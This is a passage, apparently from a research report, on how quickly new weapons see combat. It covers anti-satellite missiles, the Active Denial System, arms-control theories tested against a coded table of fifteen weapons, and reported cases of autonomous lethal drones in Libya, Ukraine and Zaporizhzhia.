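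Russia's war in Ukraine, by contrast, did offer an opportunity to use an anti-satellite missile. Ukraine relies on foreign satellites for communications and for pictures of Russian positions, and three months before the invasion Russia had shown that its missile worked. Because Russia attacks satellite services by other means, the war counts as an opportunity and Russia's not firing the missile counts as restraint. A Russian diplomat warned in 2022 that commercial satellites could become targets. In October 2026 Washington accused Russia of moving a military satellite "dangerously" close to an American-registered one believed to serve Ukraine (Livingstone 2026, *‘The West can’t stop me’*).

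Debris alone seems unlikely to stop China or Russia from using anti-satellite weapons in war, though it is the reason people mention most often. Both governments accepted debris in peacetime for the sake of a demonstration, and the Russian test sent the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter. Anti-satellite tests have left 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, and the Chinese test made about half of the total. Fragments from very low orbits fall back to Earth fairly soon. However, a campaign against dozens of satellites would leave far more debris.

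The United States has a strong reason not to attack satellites first, since it depends on its own for navigation, communications and guiding weapons. Russia depends on satellites less, but destroying an American company's satellite could bring the United States into the war in Ukraine. Russia also refrained, at least in the first years of that war, from bombing the depots in Poland that supplied Ukraine. Fear of a wider war explains both kinds of restraint, so there is no need to assume a special reluctance to attack satellites.

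Some satellites are much more dangerous to attack than others. Cook (2026), in *How China's space weapons could threaten America*, notes that early-warning systems for long-range strikes rely on satellites in higher orbits. A country that suddenly lost them might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to follow. This is a good reason to leave those satellites alone, but it doesn't apply to the internet satellites in low orbit.

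Russia would gain little by destroying a few internet satellites. Nearly 17,000 satellites are in orbit, and most provide internet, so shooting them down one missile at a time is an impractical way to cut off Ukraine. A jammer near the front can block the signals over one battlefield, and its owner can switch it off or deny using it. Jamming is therefore the better weapon for most purposes, and this, along with fear of the American response, probably explains most of Russia's restraint.

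A weapon that could disable a whole network would remove the need to attack its satellites one by one. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) reports that American intelligence believes Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit that could disable thousands of satellites. The weapon would also hit Russian and Chinese satellites, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit. No treaty forbids ordinary anti-satellite missiles. The United States promised in 2022 to stop destructive missile tests against satellites, but an American official quoted in CSIS's *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons* stressed that the promise was meant to limit testing, not the capability.

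More countries are also putting weapons into orbit. In September 2026 the United States became the first to say publicly that it had done so. In October China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth, according to people who spoke to Reuters (The Jerusalem Post's *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test*). Nobody outside China seems to know whether it hit. *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American officials see the technology as a threat to their satellites as well.

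The long record of non-use is therefore less reassuring than it looks. After 58 years without use, Sevilla and Erdil's rule for events that have never happened gives about a 15 percent chance of first use in the next ten. If we count only the five calendar years of the war in Ukraine, the same rule gives a 67 percent chance over ten more such years. Neither figure is very reliable, especially the second, but the first is lower only because it also counts decades in which nobody had much reason to fire.

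### The Active Denial System

The Active Denial System fires a beam of millimetre waves that heats the outermost layer of the skin, causing pain that makes people move away within seconds. It reaches about 500 metres, according to Physics Today's *US Army deploys heat-ray gun in Afghanistan* (2010). Defense Industry Daily reported that more than 700 volunteers had tested it and that two of them suffered second-degree burns.

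The US military sent an Active Denial System to Afghanistan in 2010 and withdrew it within months. A spokesman for the international force confirmed that nobody had used it (GrogNews, *Active Denial System Withdrawn From Afghanistan*, 2010). According to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2012), commanders did not want the press to report that they had turned a "death ray" on innocent civilians. They also knew from experience that frightened people sometimes run the wrong way, possibly towards the soldiers.

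Others agree that the obstacle was mostly political. The defence blogger Jason Sigger, quoted in *So-called Wonder Weapon given the sack*, blamed the withdrawal on policy and perception more than technical problems. *State of the Art and Evolution of High Energy Laser Weapons*, an American intelligence paper, says that policy, not law, kept the Pentagon from deploying the weapon. The machine also had practical faults, and in 2011 the Pentagon decided to redesign it to be smaller, more reliable and usable on the move.

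StrategyPage also argues that there were few occasions to use the heat ray, because attackers in Afghanistan seldom hid in crowds as they did in Somalia and Iraq. But soldiers at checkpoints had to stop people who might be attackers, and they often shot them. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the force until June 2010, said that his troops had shot an amazing number of people who turned out to be no threat. If those encounters count as occasions to use the heat ray, leaving it in storage was restraint, although it may have led to more deaths. A burn from the heat ray would have been news around the world, while checkpoint shootings were already familiar.

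Neither the Active Denial System nor the blinding laser got much beyond prototypes, so they were arguably never available. Dropping both from the list would raise the share of weapons used in war from 81 to 87 percent, but would barely change the median wait of about three years before first use.

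## Which conditions predicted use or restraint?

The best predictor of how soon a weapon saw combat was whether the country that first tested it was at war or soon would be. Of the 32 new weapons on the list, 16 had their first successful test during a war in which they would have been useful, or less than a year before one. Fourteen of those saw combat within five years, compared with four of the other 16.

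Legal scholars have mostly studied why agreements to limit weapons hold or fail, rather than which conditions predict use or restraint. Their work suggests other conditions worth testing, such as whether the enemy can retaliate with the same kind of weapon.

### Three accounts of why limits hold

Sean Watts, a law professor and American army reserve lawyer, thinks that use or restraint depends in large part on the weapon itself. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), he judges a weapon by six criteria: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have adopted it, whether ordinary field hospitals can treat its wounds, how far it threatens the existing order, and its public reputation.

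The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) lists eight factors associated with successful bans, including clear wording, earlier rules to build on and the commitment of the states that matter, but does not say how much weight each deserves.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, build on both lists. They consider a limit desirable when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. They consider it feasible when states can agree on a clear rule, follow it in practice and check whether others do, and when only a few states need to take part.

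| Condition | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| High military value | the main obstacle | common to most failed bans | the main obstacle |
| Another weapon can do the job | part of effectiveness | helps | helps |
| Unusually cruel wounds | help if doctors can't treat them normally | little direct effect | help |
| Threat to those in power | a sign that limits will fail | not listed | a reason to want limits |
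| Clear rule | not listed | helps | essential |
| Earlier ban | not listed | helps | helps |
| Public campaign | helps | helps, but far from decisive | helped with land mines |
| Few states needed | not listed | which states join matters more | helps |

Watts, Scharre and Lamberth give military value the most weight, and Crootof finds that most failed bans tried to outlaw extremely effective weapons. Watts splits military value into the power to win and the power to reach enemies that other weapons can't. His example of the power to reach enemies is flame weapons, which can reach soldiers inside bunkers. Campaigners have pointed to the suffering these weapons cause, but states have kept the right to use them on troops.

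States also give up useful weapons. Most have given up gas even though, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, the mere threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim.

Scharre and Lamberth count a weapon's threat to the powerful as a reason for wanting to limit it, while Watts counts it as a sign that the limit will fail. The crossbow fits both accounts. It let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, and popes banned its use against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century.

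Two attempts to restrict guns suggest that such limits are easier to keep when a country faces no foreign threat. Starting in 1607, the Japanese government took control of all the country's gunsmiths and bought few guns, and Japan largely did without firearms for about 250 years. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but reversed the policy in 1543, when he went to war with France. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to foreign threats, which England faced and Japan did not until American warships arrived in 1853.

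In Scharre and Lamberth's record of past limits on weapons, bans on using a weapon held more often than rules on how to use it. Of the 13 bans on use with known results, nine held wholly or mostly. The other four covered crossbows, gas shells, bombing from balloons and the bombardment of undefended towns. Of the three limits that allowed a weapon but restricted how armies could use it, those on submarines and land mines failed, and the one on incendiary weapons had mixed results. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, argues instead that countries such as the United States, China and Russia are likelier to obey rules on how to use a weapon than a ban.

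These ratings can go out of date. Scharre and Lamberth rated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as generally successful, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it.

### Limits are not the same as delays

A limit on a weapon can succeed long after the weapon's first use. The 1899 declaration on gas failed to prevent the attack at Ypres, but the 1925 protocol mostly held in the Second World War. A weapon can also go unused for years without a limit. The Tomahawk cruise missile took 15 years to reach combat, and no treaty on its use caused the delay.

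Histories of arms control also leave out most weapons. The bazooka and the Sidewinder, for example, don't appear because nobody ran a serious campaign to ban them. Some of the successes these histories include have never been seriously tested. States have kept weapons off the moon and out of Antarctica, but no war has given anyone much reason to put weapons there. Scharre and Lamberth even count the neutron warhead and the anti-satellite weapon as successes of unspoken cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, although there were few chances to use either weapon during the Cold War.

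### Fifteen weapons, coded

The three accounts can still help with forecasting if their conditions become questions that someone could have answered when a weapon first worked. Seven seem worth asking:

1. Was the country that first tested the weapon fighting a war in which it would have been useful, or did it enter one within a year?
2. Could the enemy reply in kind? (In peacetime, this means the likeliest enemy.)
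3. Did the weapon promise an important advantage that no other weapon offered?
4. Could other weapons do most of the same job?
5. Was there a clear line between using the weapon and not using it, which an enemy would recognise without discussion?
6. Was there an older prohibition to build on?
7. How many countries held the weapon?

The answer to both the third and fourth questions can be yes. The hydrogen bomb, for example, was far more powerful than any other weapon, but atomic bombs could already destroy most of the targets anyone had in mind.

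The answers should reflect what people believed at the time. When the German command used chlorine in April 1915, for example, it thought a possible way out of the trenches was worth trying. It did not know that gas would cause less than 1 percent of the deaths in the First World War and offer no great advantage.

The table gives answers to the first six questions for fifteen weapons. Ten are the main cases from the previous four sections. The other five, the V-2, Sidewinder, Styx, Tomahawk and F-117, caused much less moral alarm. The table omits the seventh question because 13 of the fifteen weapons had only one holder at the start.

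| Weapon | At war | Enemy could reply | New advantage | Substitute | Clear line | Older ban | In combat within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas cloud | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | **yes** |
| Tank | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | **yes** |
| V-2 ballistic missile | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | **yes** |
| Atomic bomb | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | **yes** |
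| Armed Predator | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Nerve agents | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Active Denial System | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Sidewinder | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Styx | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Tomahawk | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| F-117 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Thermonuclear bomb | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
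| Neutron warhead | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Anti-satellite weapon | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Blinding laser | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Some of these answers are arguable. American marines were in Somalia in early 1995, so one could say there was a war in which blinding lasers could have been used. Chlorine is counted as having no clear line against its use because the 1899 declaration covered only shells and both sides had already tried irritants, though "no gas" would have been a simple enough rule.

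Counting the rows gives the share of weapons that saw combat within five years, with and without each condition:

| Condition | Where it was present | Where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Holder at war | 5 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Enemy could reply in kind | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| New advantage | 5 of 13 | 0 of 2 |
| Substitute available | 1 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Clear line | 1 of 6 | 4 of 9 |
| Older ban | 1 of 3 | 4 of 12 |

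The best predictors of quick first use were an ongoing war and the lack of a substitute. An earlier ban made no visible difference, although three cases are too few to say much.

The result for war would be unlikely if war made no difference. Of the 3,003 ways to choose five weapons out of fifteen, only 21 take all five from the seven that had a war, a chance of 0.7 percent. This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, though, because it treats the fifteen weapons as a random sample and the answers as beyond dispute.

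The results depend on judgments such as whether the V-2 had a substitute. The table lists it as having one because Germany also had bombers, but by 1944 those bombers had great trouble reaching London. If the V-2 were listed as having no substitute, all nine weapons with a substitute would be slow and five of the six without one would be fast. Lack of a substitute would then predict the outcome better than war does. Hindsight could easily influence this judgment, because people who know that a weapon was used in a hurry are more likely to remember why its users felt they had no alternative.

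The conditions also overlap. Five of the six weapons with a clear line were also weapons the enemy could use in reply, so the table can't show whether armies held back because of the line or because of the threat of a reply. The exception is the atomic bomb, which the United States used in three weeks.

Nerve agents are the only weapon in the table that a country had while at war with an enemy able to retaliate, so anything the table implies about retaliation in wartime depends on that one case. Submarines and bombers provide two more tests, because both sides in the Second World War had them and had promised to limit their use.

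### Two limits that broke down

By the First World War, the law of the sea let a warship sink an enemy warship without warning. Before sinking a merchant ship, it had to give warning and see the crew to safety. Submarines could hardly obey this rule because they depended on stealth, were very easy to damage on the surface and had no room for rescued sailors. Russia had proposed banning submarines in 1899, when many people expected them to be useful only for defending coasts, but other delegates voted the idea down.

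German submarines mostly kept to the rules in 1914. Scharre and Lamberth partly blame Britain for what followed. Britain had begun arming merchant ships in 1913 and said publicly that the guns were only for defence, but it privately told captains to fire on a submarine that was plainly chasing them, even if it had not attacked. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, which amounted to a blockade of Germany. Germany replied in February 1915 by declaring that it might sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning.

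The United States proposed that submarines should attack merchant ships only to enforce the right to stop and search them. Germany agreed and Britain refused. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. American protests led Germany to limit its submarine attacks for a time, but in January 1917 it abandoned the limits, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States entered the war in April.

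Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules without solving the problem. Hitler told his navy to follow them on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and this time they could also report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped or sailed unlit near Britain, and later dropped the remaining limits. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

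The limits on bombing cities lasted longer. When the Second World War began, President Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany immediately bombed Poland heavily, claiming Warsaw was a defended city and therefore a legal target. Poland made only one air raid on Germany in return.

Germany was much more careful with Britain. Hitler initially prohibited air attacks on British naval forces unless Britain attacked first. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then began bombing oil, rail and factory targets in German cities, but its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit areas all over those cities.

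In August 1940, Germany still told its airmen to attack only military and industrial targets in Britain, and Hitler kept the decision on terror raids for himself. On the night of 24 August, several German crews got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler publicly threatened to wipe out British cities, and the Blitz followed.

Fear of reprisal and older rules supported both limits but did not preserve them. These two cases weaken the inference from the table that an enemy's ability to retaliate prevents use, because retaliation helped the fighting escalate, with each government thinking it was only responding to what the other had done.

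### A clear line or a willing service?

Scharre and Lamberth think restraint held better for gas than for bombing because the rule against gas was simpler. They draw on Schelling, who observed that "some gas" raises questions of how much and where, while "no gas" raises none. It was legal to bomb a railway yard but not the houses beside it, and in 1940 bombers could not reliably hit the yard without hitting the houses. Gas was also easier to control because leaders could keep it in central stores, while bombers were already in the hands of crews who could get lost.

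Legro tested three common theories against the same puzzle. The first comes from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who thought accidents in battle were unavoidable and unpredictable. His view explains why accidents happen, but not why the accidental bombing of London led to escalation while accidents with gas did not.

The second theory is the security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. It predicts escalation wherever striking first gives an advantage, because each side fears being too late. Gas seems to offer that advantage against unprepared troops or civilians. The third theory assumes that all armed services want freedom of action and prefer attack, so it predicts that all three limits would collapse.

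Legro argues, as he does for gas, that a military service plays down incidents involving a weapon that doesn't fit its way of fighting and escalates with one that does. The Royal Air Force had prepared for years to win wars by bombing an enemy's homeland.

His comparison is a problem for part of Scharre and Lamberth's explanation. They say that accident, miscalculation and emotion caused the bombing war to escalate. But there were gas accidents during the war too, including one at Bari that the Allies tried to hide, and neither side escalated. Accidents alone therefore can't explain why the bombing did.

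The clear line may still have mattered, because it made starting to use gas a large and deliberate decision. Three cases can't settle this, since gas was both the weapon with the simplest rule and the one the services liked least. The First World War, which Legro's comparison doesn't cover, is also awkward for his argument, because the German army released gas in 1915 although two senior commanders objected. Nobody yet knew how little gas would achieve, which Scharre and Lamberth give as the key difference between the two world wars.

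Legro's condition belongs with the others because researchers could code it well before a war begins, using the manuals, exercises and budgets that show how a service intends to fight. Of the fifteen weapons, the tank and the atomic bomb would be the hardest to reconcile with this condition, because both went into battle quickly without an established service behind them.

### Who was tempted?

Other technologies have also gone unused despite their apparent value. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects such cases. The group has investigated three: cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight or similar means, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and land mines appear only in a list of plausible but uninvestigated cases.

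AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of that amount in costs. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even research on it. Social disapproval was a major reason for restraint in all three cases, often backed by regulators who expect blame for approving something harmful and little credit for approving something good.

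Its main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. The world might gain trillions from a cooler climate or an earlier vaccine, but no single company or government could collect most of that. The same doubt applies to weapons in peacetime, when a country gains little by using them. It mostly disappears in war, because the army that fires the weapon benefits at once. No regulator on the battlefield can refuse permission either, although a president or a cautious general sometimes does.

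One finding about nuclear power may apply more directly to weapons. When public opposition slowed the building of nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. A weapon that an army keeps out of combat may likewise stay clumsy because engineers have fewer chances to improve it, which gives the army another reason not to use it. The Active Denial System, which was too bulky to use on the move when it went to Afghanistan, seems to be an example.

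### Trying the rule on weapons left out

A rule drawn from these fifteen weapons may describe them without predicting how others will be used. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 sets of answers, so it is easy to find a combination that fits nearly all of only fifteen weapons. For example, the rule that a weapon is used when there is a war and the enemy cannot retaliate fits every weapon except the Active Denial System.

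The aeroplane as a bomber was not among the fifteen, so it can be used to test the rule. The United States, which was the first to drop a live bomb from an aeroplane, in January 1911, was at peace. There was also a prohibition of sorts, since a 1907 conference at The Hague had renewed an 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods, though France, Germany, Japan and Russia had not ratified the renewal. The rule would have predicted a long wait, but Italy bombed Ottoman positions in Libya ten months after the American bomb was dropped.

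The prediction failed because the rule is based only on the country that ran the test, and several armies already had aeroplanes in 1911. The number of holders made no difference among the fifteen because nearly all of them started with one holder, but for aeroplanes it was probably the most useful thing to know.

The other 16 weapons left out of the table allow a broader check, using the war condition alone:

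| Holder at war when the weapon first worked | In combat within 5 years: the fifteen | In combat within 5 years: the 17 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 of 7 | 9 of 9 |
| No | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The first row holds up well. All nine left-out weapons whose makers were at war saw combat within five years, from the Agar gun in the American Civil War to the laser-guided bomb in Vietnam. The second row does not hold up, because half of the weapons first tested in peacetime also saw combat within five years. These were the aeroplane, the Maxim gun, the S-75 missile and Kinzhal. In each case, a holder of the weapon was at war soon enough. The Maxim gun arguably belongs in the first row, because Britain was fighting in Sudan when Maxim first showed it.

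This pattern is partly true by definition, since a weapon can't be used in combat without a war. But countries at war could have left their new weapons unused, and they did so in only two of the 16 cases across both groups. Germany didn't use nerve agents because it feared gas attacks on its own cities, and American commanders in Afghanistan didn't use the Active Denial System because they feared bad press.

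The 17 are not a fully independent test, since they come from the same list and six of the nine in the top row are from one world war. The war condition also covers only a weapon's first year. The hydrogen bomb had no war when it first worked, but its owners have fought several since without using it, so a war that comes later may matter less than one at the start. For a new weapon held by one country at peace, the forecast depends mainly on how soon a war comes and how many other countries have the weapon by then.

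## Have fully autonomous lethal weapons already been used?

Under a broad definition, armed forces have used autonomous weapons since at least 1855, when Russian sea mines exploded against British warships in the Baltic. A narrow definition covers only drones that use AI to pick out a target and then kill somebody. The earliest plausible report of such a killing comes from a Ukrainian test in about mid-2024, and the best documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The most famous claim, from Libya in 2020, has the weakest evidence of the three.

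### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The first version, from 2012, said "human operator". The meaning is the same because the new version defines an operator as a person, though Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed. People in the international debate have often borrowed the 2012 wording because they had no agreed definition, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

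The definition is hard to apply mainly because of the word "select". Under the directive, an operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, even if the missile determines which tank to hit, so the missile is only *semi-autonomous*. An operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has specified a type of target, which doesn't count as selecting one, so the weapon is autonomous. The same drone can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the instructions its operator gives it before launch.

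The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. Weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks don't need approval if they fire only at equipment and an operator can stop them.

The Red Cross's 2021 position defines autonomous weapons more broadly, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target. The user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when or where the strike will happen. The Red Cross regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the American directive excludes them.

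The third definition comes from the group of experts discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. Under this definition, a system still qualifies if a person set the target's parameters or if it only damages objects. The wording is provisional and leaves room to exclude some types of system later. The group's chair was still presenting changes in January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

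### From sea mines to AI drones

The table applies the three definitions to six kinds of weapon. No official list exists, so the entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and lawyers would dispute some of them.

| Weapon | What a person fixes | What the machine settles | US directive | Red Cross | CCW draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact sea mine | where it lies | nothing, it goes off when touched | excluded | yes, a rudimentary one | probably not, since it identifies nothing |
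| Homing torpedo | the ship or convoy | the path, and sometimes which ship | semi-autonomous | doubtful | doubtful |
| Automatic ship gun | when to switch it on | which incoming object to shoot | autonomous, with supervision | yes | yes, unless states exclude it |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | the area and the types of radar | which radar, and when | autonomous | yes | yes |
| AI drone that follows a target its pilot picked | the target | the last stretch of flight | semi-autonomous | no | no |
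| AI drone that searches for targets | the area and the types of target | which target, and when | autonomous | yes | yes |

Homing torpedoes, which steer towards the noise of a ship's propellers, were first used in combat in 1943. A submarine crew that fires one into a convoy may not know which ship it will hit. But under the directive the crew has still selected a target group, because the directive's examples of one include "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels".

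Ship guns are the first clear case of an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has an automatic mode in which it detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at them unless the crew stops it. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate fired at the strips, a target no person had chosen, and hit the *Missouri* with a few rounds.

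Weapons that hunt for radars search enemy territory without human supervision. Britain's ALARM missile, first used in 1991, could hang from a parachute and wait for a radar to switch on. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, circles an area until it detects a radar of a type it recognises, then dives on it. Few people protested about either weapon, perhaps because a radar gives off a distinctive signal and the only people near one are usually its crew.

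From the ground, an AI drone that chooses its own target looks the same as one that steers itself to a target chosen by a pilot. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, has warned against confusing the two when discussing videos of Russian drone strikes. According to prm.ua, he distinguishes between recognising a target, choosing it automatically and steering to it automatically. A drone that can only recognise targets and steer to them still needs a pilot to choose one.

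### Libya, 2020

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, described fighting between the Turkish-backed Tripoli government and the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that retreating soldiers and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. The panel said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

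News stories around the world reported that a killer robot had attacked people for the first time. The passage supports much less than that:

- The word "or" leaves open whether the autonomous weapons or the ordinary armed drones attacked the convoys.
- A weapon that doesn't require a link may still have one. KPBS (2021) noted that operators can fly the Kargu-2 manually or let it work autonomously, so finding one in Libya doesn't settle which mode they used.
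- The panel doesn't describe any particular attack, and doesn't say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) both pointed this out at the time. The word "casualties" does appear in the next paragraph, but it seems to refer to Haftar's Russian-made air defence systems.

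The date usually given for the attack, March 2020, which Al-Monitor and many others reported, is also uncertain. The panel says the Tripoli government announced its offensive on 27 March and the convoys came under attack after that. Its list of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date the Kargu-2 was identified. If an autonomous attack happened, it could have been at any time from late March to early June, when Haftar's forces gave up the siege of Tripoli.

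STM denied that its drone had attacked anyone autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The denial is weak evidence, since the company had advertised the drone's machine learning and would be unlikely to admit breaching an arms embargo. The claim of an autonomous attack has persisted. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case for teaching the law of war, reprints the passage under a title that presents the use as fact.

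The same list includes a better but rarely mentioned candidate, a Harpy that the panel identified in Libya on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2. Nobody disputes that the Harpy picks its own targets. But the list records illegal deliveries, so it doesn't show that anyone launched the Harpy. Its targets would also have been radars.

### Ukraine, about mid-2024

The second claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, and is about his own side. At an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, he told New Scientist that Ukraine had once sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats the main points. The attack took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, and the drones sent back no video and had no connection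 to a pilot. Ukrainian pilots later flew other drones over the area and reported "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

People set the search area in advance. According to dev.ua (2026), the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before they began to search. Within that area the software chose what to attack, and by Kokhanovskyy's account it would attack anything it found. If he is right, the attack meets all three definitions, and the targets included people.

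One reason to believe Kokhanovskyy is that he spoke on the record, at an official event, about something his government had reason to keep quiet. Ukraine's rules forbid its drones to choose human targets in the final stage of an attack, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine insists in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that a human still decides on every strike. But Kokhanovskyy makes drones and wants those rules changed, and a story about drones that leave everything dead is good advertising. According to Small Wars Journal, he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones in which a human steps in only at the end.

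Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. The physical evidence the article describes is also thin. The area was one of the most heavily fought over in the war, so a pilot who finds two bodies there can't tell from the air which weapon killed them.

The story has become firmer as others repeat it. Kokhanovskyy's "couple of soldiers" became two soldiers in Small Wars Journal and several in dev.ua. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) stated as fact in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that at least two combatants had died. All of these versions seem to come from Kokhanovskyy.

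Still, the account is more likely true than not. The task was feasible in 2024, when a small onboard computer could already recognise a truck or a person in a camera image. The account also sounds like a real trial, with a few drones, a limited area, a check afterwards and apparently no rush to repeat it. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans involved worked better.

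### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In August The New York Times reported, on the word of Ukrainian officials and specialists, that an experimental AI system had guided it with no human involved. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) summarises the evidence:

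- The Molniya drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition.
- Nobody had encrypted the module, so specialists could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and the code that, they said, listed the kinds of target it would attack.

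An operator had sent the drone to that particular petrol station. Near the end of the flight, the software was supposed to find the propane tanks and aim at them, but The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building next to the station and blew up short of the tanks. The attack still counts as combat use, which doesn't require the weapon to work.

The attack may not count as autonomous under the American directive, though. The operator chose one petrol station, and its propane tanks closely resemble what the directive says an operator can select, a "discrete group of potential targets". On that reading the drone was semi-autonomous, like a missile that picks one armoured vehicle from a formation its operator chose. Castellanos-Jankiewicz takes the opposite view of the same facts, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

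The answer depends on where the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia began its search, which nobody has published. The directive counts a homing weapon as semi-autonomous if its users have made it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. In www1.ru's *"Molniya-2" drones, invulnerable to electronic warfare, have received a new combat function* (2026), a Russian crew member with the call sign Artist describes a version that takes over within about 500 metres of its destination and attacks by itself if it loses its link. In a city, an area that size could contain many objects that resemble a propane tank. But Artist also says that the AI mostly helps beginners with a difficult dive, which sounds more like steering the drone than choosing its target.

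The case fits the CCW draft's definition more easily, because a weapon can still qualify when its user sets the target's parameters. Its fit with the Red Cross definition is somewhere in between, because the user knew the place and approximate time of the attack but not the exact object the weapon would hit.

The three people killed by the Russian drone were bystanders to an attack on fuel tanks, and neither the operator nor the software had picked them out. In the Ukrainian test, the software was looking for soldiers as well as other targets. Anyone who thinks a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person will find the Ukrainian test worse in principle, even though the Russian drone killed civilians.

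Some retellings also drop the qualifiers from the claim that this attack was a first. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington called it the first documented case in which a *Russian* autonomous drone had killed civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) likewise described these as the first such deaths inflicted by Russia.

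### Other claims up to December 2026

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing on 13 November 2026, names only the Ukrainian test and the Zaporizhzhia attack as deadly cases. No later killing had been reported with comparable evidence by early December, but there are several other claims of attacks that killed no one or have no death count.

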